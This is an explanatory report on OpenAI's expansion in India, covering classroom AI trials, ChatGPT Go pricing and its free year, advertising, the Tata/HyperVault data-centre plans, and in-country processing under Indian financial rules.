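The trial has two weaknesses. Before it started, seven of the 22 AI schools withdrew because the government had assigned their teachers to update the electoral roll, while no school in the comparison group left for that reason. That left 15 AI schools and 21 comparison schools, and 1,126 of the 1,395 pupils who started remained at the end. Bhardwaj and Bhutoria also registered the study after collecting the data, so they call their hypotheses exploratory. Their registry entry contains no results. Even a clear success would show only that teachers can use AI well in class, since the pupils never used the system themselves.

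Google's product will also be tested in a trial registered in August, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2026), which will measure science scores in Indian junior schools. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) already reports an encouraging result from India, but the result comes from supervised school sessions with Khan Academy's online lessons, so it is better evidence for supervision than for chatbots.

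Studies from other countries have found both gains and harm. The most worrying one for India is *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), for which Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 secondary pupils in China for 30 months and compared those who started using AI at different times. According to PPC Land, homework scores rose by 18% and time spent on homework fell by about a third, but closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. The pupils chose their own tools and used them as they liked, which is also how most Indian students use ChatGPT. Because nobody assigned AI at random, something else that changed when a pupil started using it could explain part of the drop in exam scores.

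A randomised trial in Turkey supports the same conclusion. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school pupils GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, for mathematics practice. Pupils who used a plain chatbot later did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without AI, according to the summary on Human-AI Coevolution. The harm almost disappeared with a second version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

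Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found learning gains with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in half of the rooms could use AI. In a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead.

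The students' results seemed to depend on how they used AI. About 61% of those who used it treated it as a tutor, mostly asking for explanations. Another 9% had it do the work, and they handed in better essays on the day but wrote no better than the control group a week later. The comparison is only suggestive, because that 9% is probably fewer than ten people and students chose how to use AI.

The Chinese and American results can be reconciled by looking at how much control students had over their time. At Middlebury, everyone worked in a supervised room with the same time limit, so students who saved time on writing spent more of it reading. The Chinese pupils worked at home and could stop early, and their homework time fell by a third. An Indian student with an assignment due the next day is in much the same position as the Chinese pupils. However, the Indian schoolchildren in the Central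 Square Foundation's survey mostly reported using AI for practice and explanations, the kind of use that helped in the American experiment. This is only mildly reassuring, because children may not be candid about copying when someone surveys their household.

Tutoring software built for schools has done better. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils helped by Google's tutoring model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with only human tutors. The trial was small and run by the product's makers, and the model drafted messages for human tutors, so the result doesn't apply to a teenager using ChatGPT alone.

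### Teachers' objections

Indian schools are worried mainly about cheating, and OpenAI largely agrees with them. "Students are using it as a shortcut tool, as a cheating tool," Gupta said at an event, according to Kanchwala's *Students Using AI As A Shortcut Or Cheating Tool Is Worrisome*. He accepted that this would compromise their learning and said students shouldn't use ChatGPT just to get their homework done. He found universities more positive, and said lecturers were talking about updating their courses and replacing 30-year-old case studies. At the University of California, by contrast, faculty leaders complained that the administration had rushed its deal through without enough consultation.

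Gupta says schools should teach students to use AI properly instead of keeping it out, and should do so by training teachers. "Teachers are where policy becomes practice," he told the New Indian Express. Research gives this some support, since guided use has generally gone better than unguided use. But India has around ten million schoolteachers, and the only figure OpenAI has published for completed training is 350 educators at one private school. Students could start using ChatGPT before their teachers were trained, and in August 2025 OpenAI was already running a media campaign across India about what it could do for students in their studies and personal lives.

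Gupta also said that AI in education should be judged by whether students learn better, not by how much they use it, and that it was too early to tell whether the university partnerships had improved learning.

OpenAI has also added a study mode to ChatGPT, which uses questions to guide students through problems step by step. The company says feedback from learners in India inspired it. The mode resembles the version that did little harm in Turkey, except that students using ChatGPT at home can switch it off, which the Turkish pupils couldn't do.

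## Prices, free offers and advertising

OpenAI makes money from individual users in India through subscriptions, the cheapest of which costs 399 rupees a month, and, since August 2026, through advertising. Neither is likely to bring in much yet. OpenAI gave the 399-rupee plan away for much of the past year, and the first users' free year ended only in November. OpenAI hasn't said how many of them now pay.

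### ChatGPT Go at 399 rupees

ChatGPT Go launched in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, then under $5 and about $4.20 at the August 2026 exchange rate. (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) mistakenly gave 399 rupees as the price for a year.) The same plan has cost $8 a month in the United States since January 2026, nearly twice the Indian price.

At launch, Go subscribers could send ten times as many messages as free users, and they also got image generation and file uploads. They could pay without a credit card through UPI (Unified Payments Interface), India's instant bank payment system.

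The plan sold well at first. OpenAI's paying users in India more than doubled within a month, according to 91mobiles' *ChatGPT Go subscription available for free for 12 months in India*. OpenAI didn't publish the starting number, but it was probably small, because ChatGPT Plus had been the cheapest plan until then. In late October, Outlook Respawn's *OpenAI To Offer Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Plan in India* (2025) called it a challenge for the company to increase paid subscriptions in India.

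### The free year

OpenAI then offered Go free for twelve months, from 4 November 2025, to anyone in India who was new to ChatGPT or on the free plan. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was to "help more people across India easily access and benefit from advanced AI", TelecomTalk reported. OpenAI also presented the offer as support for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme.

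OpenAI also gave the free year to existing Go subscribers, giving up income from Indians who had just shown they would pay. This suggests that it cared more about gaining users than about revenue at that point.

The offer was a free trial that became a paid subscription unless the user cancelled. Users first had to enter a card or UPI account, which was the catch in The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025). According to Sharma's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Go Free for 12 Months in India Starts Today* (2025), the subscription renewed every month for free, and OpenAI would start charging the normal price after twelve months. Anyone who cancelled early lost Go at the end of that month and couldn't claim the offer again on the same account.

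Because of that last rule, anyone who wanted the full year had to leave the payment authorisation in place until the final month and then remember to cancel. Many free trials instead let people cancel on the first day and still use the whole trial. The people who started paying in November 2026 will therefore include some who forgot to cancel as well as those who chose to pay.

Some users also had trouble signing up at the start. OpenAI checked UPI accounts with a one-rupee charge, and India TV collected complaints from people who had approved the charge several times without getting the plan.

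### Advertising on the Free and Go plans

OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States in February 2026 and announced them for India on 27 August. exchange4media's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in India* (2026) reported that more than 50 brands would start advertising that week, with WPP and Omnicom as the first advertising agencies. Only logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans see the adverts. Smaller businesses can buy them directly, with a minimum budget of 725 rupees ($7.60) a day. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) linked the launch to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

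Adverts appear below ChatGPT's answers, labelled as sponsored. OpenAI's system chooses an advert by comparing the conversation with each advert's text, the web page it links to and any "context hints", in which advertisers describe the conversations they want to appear beside. If the user has left personalisation on, the system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier adverts.

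*Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction for when several adverts would fit. OpenAI hasn't published the formula, but in the usual version the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a phone maker bids 40 rupees a click with a relevance score of 0.5, and a travel site bids 30 rupees with a score of 1. The travel site wins by 30 to 20 and pays about 20 rupees a click. A large budget therefore helps an advertiser but doesn't guarantee that it wins every auction.

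OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click, though this advice isn't specific to India. At those prices, the minimum Indian budget would buy about two clicks a day, but clicks in India probably cost much less.

OpenAI doesn't show adverts near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, or in Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to its memory. It also refuses political adverts and doesn't show adverts to accounts that it believes belong to children. Companies in sensitive businesses, such as health or finance, can advertise if they meet stricter conditions.

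Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. They don't get a user's name, chats or memories, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a set of answers for users. However, if a user chooses to message an advertiser through an advert, the advertiser sees those messages.

These promises limit what advertisers learn about users, but not what OpenAI learns. Advertisers can add code to their websites that sends OpenAI a record when someone who clicked an advert later buys something. In some markets, the code can also match customers using scrambled versions of the details they type into forms. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, found no statement from OpenAI on whether it personalises adverts in India. OpenAI probably does, because it names only the European Economic Area and Switzerland as places where personalised adverts aren't initially available.

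Go subscribers pay 399 rupees a month and still see adverts. People on the free plan can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages and give up tools such as image generation, but OpenAI doesn't offer Go subscribers that choice. To avoid adverts, they have to move down to the free plan and use its ad-free option, or move up to Plus. The ad-free option varies by region.

OpenAI brought adverts to 40 other countries before India, even though India has a large number of users and was the first country to get Go. exchange4media's *India gave ChatGPT users. Can it now give OpenAI ad revenue?* (2026) suggested two reasons. Matching adverts to conversations is hard when people switch between English, Hindi and other languages, and advertisers pay less to reach an Indian than someone in a rich country. The language explanation isn't very convincing, because OpenAI launched adverts in 31 European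 countries, with many languages between them, only days before India. Low advertising prices explain the order better.

No advertising results from India are public. Worldwide, OpenAI was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to its post *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Adverts had only just launched in India, so almost none of that revenue can have come from there. PPC Land put OpenAI's internal target for 2026 at $2.4 billion. The best outside data are mostly American. The analytics company Similarweb found adverts in 26% of ChatGPT answers in August, and users clicked on one in 200 of those adverts.

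### When the first free years ended

The first free subscriptions reached their anniversary on 4 November 2026. The day before, Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) warned readers to check their own date. The charge comes a year after each person signed up, so the free years end gradually. The Reserve Bank of India requires a notice at least 24 hours before a recurring payment, which should reduce accidental payments.

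*ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported on 10 November that OpenAI was offering some users who tried to leave Go for 99 rupees a month, about a dollar, for three months. To get the offer, users were advised to go through the cancellation process, give price as their reason and name Google's Gemini as their replacement. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether those answers affect the offer. OpenAI hasn't said who qualifies, how long the offer will last, or whether it is only a test.

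The 75% discount for departing subscribers shows that OpenAI expected the full price to put some people off. It doesn't prove that large numbers were cancelling, because companies commonly use such discounts to keep subscribers. The regular price was still 399 rupees on 1 December, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026).

OpenAI had also made Go harder to sell by improving the free plan. In 2025, Go offered ten times the free plan's message limit, but according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, both plans now include unlimited everyday text chats. Subscribers still get more images, file uploads and data analysis, and a longer memory. Those extras could be worth 399 rupees to someone who works with spreadsheets every day, but a student who mostly types questions would lose little by going back to the free plan.

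Singh told the Economic Times that OpenAI's challenge was to turn active users into paying subscribers as they found practical uses for ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes. He didn't say how many Indians were paying.

### The promised UPI news

Singh also said that he expected announcements about UPI and payments "in the coming weeks". None seems to have followed by early December.

Indians could already subscribe through UPI, so he must have meant more than that. OpenAI's *Multi‑currency billing* lists UPI as a payment method for Go and Plus, but not for the more expensive Pro plan or for Business. OpenAI could extend UPI to those two plans, but this would turn few free users into subscribers, because hardly anyone goes straight from the free plan to Pro.

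Another possibility is shopping inside ChatGPT. On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents pay for purchases (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*, 2026). This isn't the promised Indian news either, since the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that the wallet was starting with adult Pro subscribers in the United States, who have to approve each payment. A version that worked with UPI would let OpenAI take part in Indian purchases even when the buyer has no subscription, but OpenAI hasn't announced one.

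### What subscriptions could bring in

OpenAI doesn't publish its revenue from India. The Punjabi-language newspaper Punjabi Jagran made the most specific public estimate in July 2026. The newspaper assumed that 1% of 100 million Indian users paid an average of at least 800 rupees a month, which comes to 9.6 billion rupees a year, or about $100 million.

This estimate is rough because it covers OpenAI and Anthropic together, while the 100 million users are OpenAI's own count, and the newspaper didn't explain where the 1% came from. It's plausible for July, when many Go subscribers were paying nothing. Worldwide, about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying when it had 900 million, according to The Decoder. Punjabi Jagran also reported that Indians account for 20% of the world's AI app downloads, so India's share of users is much larger than its share of revenue.

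The table shows how annual revenue would vary with the share of users who pay. It uses OpenAI's February count of 100 million weekly users and assumes that everyone who pays buys Go at the full price of 399 rupees a month for twelve months, or 4,788 rupees a year. The exchange rate is 95 rupees to the dollar. The paying shares of 2%, 5% and 10% are assumptions, not estimates of how many Indians pay.

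| Assumed share paying | Subscribers | Revenue a year in rupees | Revenue a year in dollars | Compared with $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 million | 9.6 billion | $101 million | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5 million | 23.9 billion | $252 million | 1.3% |
| 10% | 10 million | 47.9 billion | $504 million | 2.5% |

OpenAI hasn't published its total revenue for 2026, so the last column uses an older figure. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that revenue had reached a rate of more than $20 billion a year in 2025. The 2026 total is probably higher, which would make India's share smaller than the table shows.

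With the roughly 200 million weekly users implied for November, every amount would double. Even then, if 10% of them paid, India would bring in about $1 billion, or 5% of $20 billion, from about a sixth of ChatGPT's users. The calculation leaves out taxes, app store commissions and the cost of running the models, which reduce what OpenAI keeps. It also leaves out Plus and Pro, which would add to the total. If all subscribers paid 99 rupees instead of 399, revenue would fall by three-quarters for as long as the discount lasted.

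Advertising could plausibly bring in about as much as Go subscriptions. WPP Media, part of one of OpenAI's partner agencies, expects India's advertising market to reach 2.02 trillion rupees in 2026, with 68% of it, or about $14.5 billion, digital. If ChatGPT won 1% of the digital market, OpenAI would earn about $145 million a year, more than from 2 million Go subscribers. Like the subscriber figure, the 1% is an assumption, and Google and Meta have had many years to win over the same advertisers.

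Advertising appeals to OpenAI because it doesn't depend on persuading people to pay. If 5% of users subscribe, OpenAI can still show adverts to the other 95%, and to Go subscribers. But users who wouldn't pay 399 rupees a month may not be worth much to advertisers. Students are a large part of ChatGPT's audience in India, and many have little money to spend.

### Google with Jio and Perplexity with Airtel

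OpenAI's rivals were giving away more expensive plans through India's two largest mobile operators. In July 2025, Airtel began offering its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search engine. Google and Jio followed on 30 October, two days after OpenAI announced its free year, by offering eligible Jio customers 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan.

Airtel and Jio could promote both companies' offers directly to their hundreds of millions of existing customers, while OpenAI had to bring people to its own website or app and persuade them to enter payment details. The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that it can charge users who stay after the free period without asking them to sign up again.

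It's too early to compare how the three offers ended, because Google's 18-month plans won't start to expire until the end of April 2027. The first Perplexity subscriptions through Airtel expired in July 2026, and the first of OpenAI's in November. A Jio customer who doesn't want to pay for ChatGPT Go may therefore still have Google's plan for free. This makes it harder for OpenAI to start charging in November, and could explain why users trying to get the 99-rupee offer were told to name Gemini.

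None of the three companies has published the share of users who started paying. By early July 2026, just before the first Airtel subscriptions ended, Perplexity had introduced an Indian plan at $2.50 a month, according to Punjabi Jagran. That is less than the price of ChatGPT Go and well below the normal $20 for Perplexity Pro. The low price is a small clue that Perplexity didn't expect many Indians to go from paying nothing to paying $20.

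### Do free plans widen access or buy users?

Critics of the free offers say AI companies are getting Indians used to a product before making them pay for it. Experts quoted by Punjabi Jagran predicted in July that ChatGPT and similar services would build a habit and then start charging a dollar or two. Four months later, OpenAI made an offer at about that price, 99 rupees, though it was for people who were leaving a 399-rupee plan.

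The other criticism concerns data. exchange4media called India a "great data mine" that has never been a very lucrative market, because Indians use online services heavily but bring in little revenue each. OpenAI may use conversations on Go to improve its models unless the user opts out, whether the user has the free year or pays 399 rupees. But the free year probably only modestly increased the data OpenAI collected, since many of those who took it were already using the free plan.

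OpenAI replies that low prices and adverts give more people access to AI. Raji told Business Standard in October that advertising could help support the free plan and make OpenAI's services available to more people. OpenAI had already written in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts help pay for the computing behind its free and low-cost plans.

The free year was below cost in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI paid to run the service and charged nothing for it. OpenAI doesn't publish what it costs to serve a typical Indian subscriber, so outsiders can't tell whether the normal 399 rupees covers it. Selling below cost is most harmful when it drives out competitors and lets the survivor raise prices, but there's little sign of that so far. Google and Perplexity made free offers of their own, and OpenAI was offering some users discounts when its free year ended. Indian AI companies such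 as Sarvam are more exposed, because they have to compete with free products and can't afford to give their own away for long. But Punjabi Jagran's sources said professionals chose foreign models because they were more powerful, so higher prices for ChatGPT might not have helped Sarvam much.

The argument that free offers widen access is stronger for the free plan than for the free year. The free year gave people more images, uploads and analysis for twelve months, but only if they had a card or UPI account, and many would have used ChatGPT anyway. The free plan gives unlimited text chats to anyone with a phone and an internet connection, and it doesn't end after a year. In return, users see adverts and, unless they change the settings, let OpenAI learn from their conversations. For someone who can't spare 399 rupees a month, that is probably a good deal, provided they know about the settings.

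## The Tata data centre and processing data inside India

OpenAI's biggest infrastructure promise in February was to rent data centre space from Tata. By early December 2026, there was no sign that any of it was running, and neither company had confirmed where it would be. In November, OpenAI began answering some business requests inside India, but probably on another company's servers. OpenAI still does not guarantee that ordinary ChatGPT conversations stay in the country.

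### Who pays for what

TCS set up HyperVault in 2025 to build data centres for AI. Shinde reported in *TPG to pump $1 billion into TCS data centre business HyperVault* that TCS had never invested in a business that needs so much capital. The American investment firm TPG agreed to put in $1 billion, and the two companies together committed up to 180 billion rupees (about $2 billion) over several years. Hart (2026) reported in *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* that TPG's contribution can't exceed 88.2 billion rupees. That is 49% of the total, so TCS keeps control.

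HyperVault mainly rents out data-centre space. TCS executives described a "colocation-based model" to investors in October 2025, according to a summary in *Earnings call transcript*. In this model, the landlord provides the building, power, cooling and security, and tenants bring their own computers. Kotak Neo's *TCS Bets Big on AI Infrastructure with New 1 GW Data Centre* also describes the product as "passive infrastructure", with clients responsible for computing and storage. If OpenAI's lease follows this pattern, Tata and TPG pay for the data centre, while OpenAI or one of its partners pays for the chips.

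The chips cost far more than the building. Together with its partners, HyperVault expects to spend up to 700 billion rupees on a one-gigawatt campus in Hyderabad, or about $740 million per 100 megawatts. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI computing involved roughly $35 billion of his company's products. At that rate, chips and related equipment for 100 megawatts would cost about $3.5 billion, nearly five times as much as the building. OpenAI didn't say in February who would buy the chips.

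The data centre lease could grow to a gigawatt, but only the first 100 megawatts are firm, and OpenAI hasn't published the rent or the length of the lease. Ten weeks before the summit, the two companies were discussing a lease of at least 500 megawatts, according to *TCS in advanced talks with OpenAI to Develop India's next-gen AI computing* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources quoted by the technology site The Information. If that report was right, the final deal has a much smaller firm commitment than the lease they were discussing, but could grow larger.

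### Where it will be

Press reports and company filings point to four sites, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of them.

The first 100 megawatts will most likely be in Navi Mumbai, a planned city across the harbour from Mumbai. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *TCS eyes AWS, OpenAI tie-ups for 120 MW Navi Mumbai data centre* reported that TCS was talking to OpenAI and Amazon about becoming the main tenants of HyperVault's first project there. The planned capacity of about 120 megawatts would be enough for OpenAI's lease but would leave little room for Amazon. According to NiftyTrader's *AWS, OpenAI in Talks to Anchor TCS’ Navi Mumbai Data Centre*, TCS aimed to open the site in about 18 months, which would be around July 2027. That fits the forecast TCS gave investors in October 2025, when it expected its first data centre revenue in 18 to 24 months.

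In July the Economic Times reported that TCS had secured 200 acres for OpenAI's first data centre in India at a different site, in Anakapalli district on the coast of Andhra Pradesh. Neither company had confirmed the purpose of the land, according to w.media's *TCS adds Anakapalli and Pune sites to fuel its data center push* (2026). Oladimeji's *Tata Acquires Land in India for Planned OpenAI Data Centers* (2026) notes that TCS also bought 88 acres near Pune, in western India, though it was also unconfirmed whether OpenAI would use that site.

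The Hyderabad campus is the largest and best documented of the four. HyperVault told the stock exchange in September that it had secured 264 acres for a campus of up to one gigawatt, to be built in phases as customers and technology require, according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). The company described the customers as "frontier AI companies and hyperscalers" (the biggest cloud companies) but didn't name OpenAI. The plan grew out of a meeting in Davos in January, before the OpenAI deal became public, according to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026). There is no good evidence yet that Hyderabad is OpenAI's gigawatt, although the sizes match.

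Hart gives 2 June 2028 as the target for inaugurating the Hyderabad campus. Politics probably influenced the date, which is the anniversary of the founding of Telangana, the state whose capital is Hyderabad. A first phase could open with most of the gigawatt of capacity still unbuilt.

If OpenAI's first capacity is in Navi Mumbai, it could arrive in the second half of 2027. If it is in Anakapalli, where TCS secured land only in mid-2026, 2028 or later seems more realistic. Either way, no data centre being open in December 2026 doesn't mean the project is late.

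### How big 100 megawatts is

Companies measure a data centre's size by its power because electricity limits how many chips it can run. TCS plans racks (cabinets of chips) that draw more than 160 kilowatts each, according to Particle.news' *TCS Details Next Phase of AI Shift With India High-Density Data Centers*. At 160 kilowatts each, 100 megawatts would power at most 625 racks.

TCS and the chipmaker AMD are also developing a rack for HyperVault based on AMD's Helios design, according to Developing Telecoms' *OpenAI partners with Tata to boost India's AI infrastructure* (2026). A Helios rack holds 72 AI chips, so 625 racks would hold about 45,000. If cooling and other equipment used a fifth of the power, there would be enough left for only 500 racks, or 36,000 chips. OpenAI might choose another supplier, but Nvidia also sells racks with 72 chips, so about 40,000 chips is a reasonable estimate.

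OpenAI's first 100 megawatts would be large by Indian standards. They would add about 5% to the country's total data centre capacity, which was about 1.9 gigawatts in the 2026 financial year, according to KPMG (2026). The government's IndiaAI Mission, which rents computing to Indian researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices, had gathered about 38,000 AI chips by early 2026, most of them older and less powerful than those in a new data centre.

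The Tata data centre's capacity is small by OpenAI's standards. The company's main Stargate site in the United States, at Abilene in Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, twelve times as much. OpenAI aims to have 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029.

The 100 megawatts would also fall short of India's share of ChatGPT's users. Friar wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing in 2025. The Tata lease equals about 5% of that, while India had about a sixth of ChatGPT's weekly users by November. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI uses a lot of its computing for training and research, and most Indians are on the free plan, which costs less to serve. Even so, data centres outside India will probably still process many Indian requests after the first Tata site opens.

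### Electricity and water

A site drawing 100 megawatts all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours. India uses about 1,400 kilowatt-hours per person a year, including electricity used by factories and farms, so the site would use about as much as 600,000 people. At one gigawatt, it would use about as much as 6 million people, or about half a percent of the country's electricity.

India as a whole could supply this much power without much trouble, but delivering it to one place day and night is harder. HyperVault says the Hyderabad campus will use green energy, though coal still supplies most of India's electricity and solar panels produce nothing after dark. The campus could pair solar and wind farms with large batteries. A cheaper option, which many companies also call green, is to buy enough renewable electricity to match the campus's use over a year while drawing mostly coal power at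 night. HyperVault didn't say in its September filing which it meant.

Water is a bigger worry in some of the cities where companies want to build, including Mumbai, Bengaluru and Chennai. *India’s TCS gets TPG to fund half of $2B AI data center* noted when TPG invested that HyperVault's dense, liquid-cooled design uses scarce resources in a country already short of water.

Liquid cooling doesn't have to use much water. The direct-to-chip system planned for Hyderabad recirculates liquid through metal plates on the chips to absorb their heat. Water use depends on how the site then gets rid of that heat. Cooling towers evaporate water, while dry coolers blow air over pipes, which saves water but uses more electricity and works less well in hot weather. Temperatures in Hyderabad often pass 40°C in May, when the city's water supplies are also under the most strain.

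HyperVault promises "water-neutral design principles" in Hyderabad. Companies usually call a site water-neutral if they restore or save as much water as it consumes, sometimes in another place or season. A campus could meet that standard and still compete with its neighbours for water in a dry month such as May. *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the promise with the European Union's requirement that data centres report their water use every year. Outsiders could check HyperVault's claim only if it published similar figures.

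### Where a request from India goes

OpenAI offers businesses separate guarantees for where their data is stored (data residency) and where it is processed (inference residency). In 2025, according to VentureBeat, an Indian company could store its content in India, but OpenAI offered inference residency only in the United States.

Suppose a lender in Mumbai uses the API to summarise loan applications, and has both guarantees. Its request would travel like this:

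1. The lender's software extracts the text of an application and sends it to OpenAI's Indian address for API requests.
2. OpenAI's system checks the lender's account and passes the request to a suitable machine. Billing records, usage statistics and other "system data" that don't contain the lender's content may leave India.
3. The model reads the application and writes the summary on chips in India.
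4. OpenAI returns the summary to the lender. The machine may keep encrypted working data for up to 24 hours so that it can handle similar requests faster.

If the lender has only data residency, the third step could take place in another country, where OpenAI may also hold the application temporarily. Neither guarantee covers the lender's own systems, so the data would still leave India if the lender's software sent the finished summary to an email service in Singapore.

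The two guarantees are available for different products:

| Service | Where OpenAI or Amazon stores content | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Go and Plus | No Indian guarantee | No Indian guarantee |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, with Indian data residency | India | Possibly abroad |
| API, with Indian storage only | India | Possibly abroad |
| API, with Indian storage and processing | India, but OpenAI keeps very little | India |
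| Amazon Bedrock, with Indian processing | Depends on the customer's settings | India |

Nearly all of ChatGPT's Indian users are in the first row. The second row includes the Indian universities with ChatGPT Edu and the Tata employees who get ChatGPT Enterprise. An October version of OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed local processing for these licences only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Even there, OpenAI guarantees local processing only for the work done on AI chips. It may still use servers in another country to extract text from an uploaded PDF or route a request.

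### The service of November 2026

OpenAI announced local processing in India for its API on 12 November, though its *Versionshinweise* (2026), the German edition of its release notes, dates the launch to 10 November. The service runs one model, GPT-6 Luna. Customers can reach it through the Responses API and the Chat Completions API, two formats for sending requests and receiving answers. OpenAI suggested using the service to summarise documents, draft replies and help employees analyse information, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to process AI requests in India to meet data localisation needs* (2026).

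The model accepts text and images but outputs only text, and customers need extra approval to send images. It also can't use the tools that OpenAI normally hosts alongside its models, according to Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026). A customer whose application relies on OpenAI's built-in file search, for example, would have to supply its own.

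The November service falls well short of what OpenAI described in February, when it said the Tata data centre would let its "most advanced models" run in India. The service doesn't include OpenAI's strongest models, which are called Astra.

To process data in India, a customer first needs OpenAI's approval for "zero data retention" and must sign a contract amendment. OpenAI normally keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for misuse, and zero data retention keeps the customer's content out of those logs. Nitin Bawankule, who runs OpenAI's business sales in India, said local processing would give Indian developers and start-ups more scope to build. That may be true for some, but a three-person start-up will find the approval process much harder than a bank with lawyers and a large contract will.

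Zero data retention also makes OpenAI's promise to store supported content in India less important than it sounds, because OpenAI keeps hardly any content from the customers who qualify. It does retain some, such as images that its system flags as possible child abuse. OpenAI also reserves the right to end a customer's zero retention for a particular model after giving written notice. The customer would presumably then lose Indian processing for that model too, since it depends on zero retention.

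OpenAI charges 10% more for regional storage or processing with newer models, according to its developer documentation. One recent version of that documentation still listed India as a storage-only region, which contradicts the release notes. The release notes are probably right, because they describe this specific launch and match what OpenAI told the press.

OpenAI hasn't said whose servers run the service. They are probably not Tata's, since HyperVault expected its first site to open in 2027. OpenAI launched local processing in Japan and Australia on the same day, which suggests that it rents machines from a cloud company that operates in all three countries. Microsoft and Amazon both do, and both supply OpenAI with computing, but no public information confirms which one it is.

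Amazon was already running OpenAI models in India under its own name. On 18 August it added GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna to Bedrock, its service for using AI models from different companies. Bedrock's Indian option sends requests only to data centres in India, such as those in Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). Amazon says the models run on its own infrastructure. An Indian bank could therefore have its requests to an OpenAI model processed in India three months before OpenAI sold that option directly, and without Tata's involvement.

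### Why banks care about location

Bawankule said some Indian businesses had held back from using AI for important work because they needed the information processed in India. OpenAI mentioned financial companies in particular. Its argument is plausible, but Indian rules vary more than it suggests.

The best-known rule covers payment data. In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, ordered payment companies to store all their payment data only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of international transactions. It clarified in 2019 that they could process payments abroad if they deleted the data there and brought it back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. A payment company may therefore be able to use a model abroad, but it has to prove that no data stays there, which it doesn't have to do if the data is processed in India.

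The securities regulator is stricter about processing. Its 2023 rules on cloud services require stock exchanges, brokers and other firms it supervises to keep and process their data within India, and to use cloud data centres that the IT ministry has approved. A broker considering OpenAI's November service would need to know who runs the servers, which OpenAI hasn't made public. With Bedrock, the broker at least knows that it is dealing with Amazon.

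Banks also have to follow the Reserve Bank's rules on outsourcing IT, which hold them responsible for what a supplier does and require them to give the regulator access to relevant records. These rules still apply when a model runs in Mumbai. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* likewise said of Amazon's service that processing data in India doesn't automatically make a company compliant. India's general data protection law is looser than the financial rules and allows most transfers abroad unless the government restricts them.

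To attract data centres, the government also proposed a tax holiday in the budget of 1 February 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI for India. It would run until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services worldwide. They would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profits India can tax. This rewards companies more for exporting from India than for serving Indians. OpenAI could benefit if it used Tata's data centre to answer requests from Indonesia or Kenya, provided access to an AI model counts as a cloud service. The tax holiday also makes the larger, one-gigawatt version of the project more attractive.

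### What "sovereign" means here

Running a model in India gives the country some control. Indian regulators and courts have jurisdiction over the data centre and its owner, and businesses can keep sensitive information out of foreign data centres. But OpenAI owns the model and decides which version to offer, to whom and on what terms, and it has to obey American law wherever its servers are.

This problem became real on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Indian companies that had built products on either model presumably had to find a replacement for those 19 days, though there doesn't seem to be any public account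 of how the order affected them.

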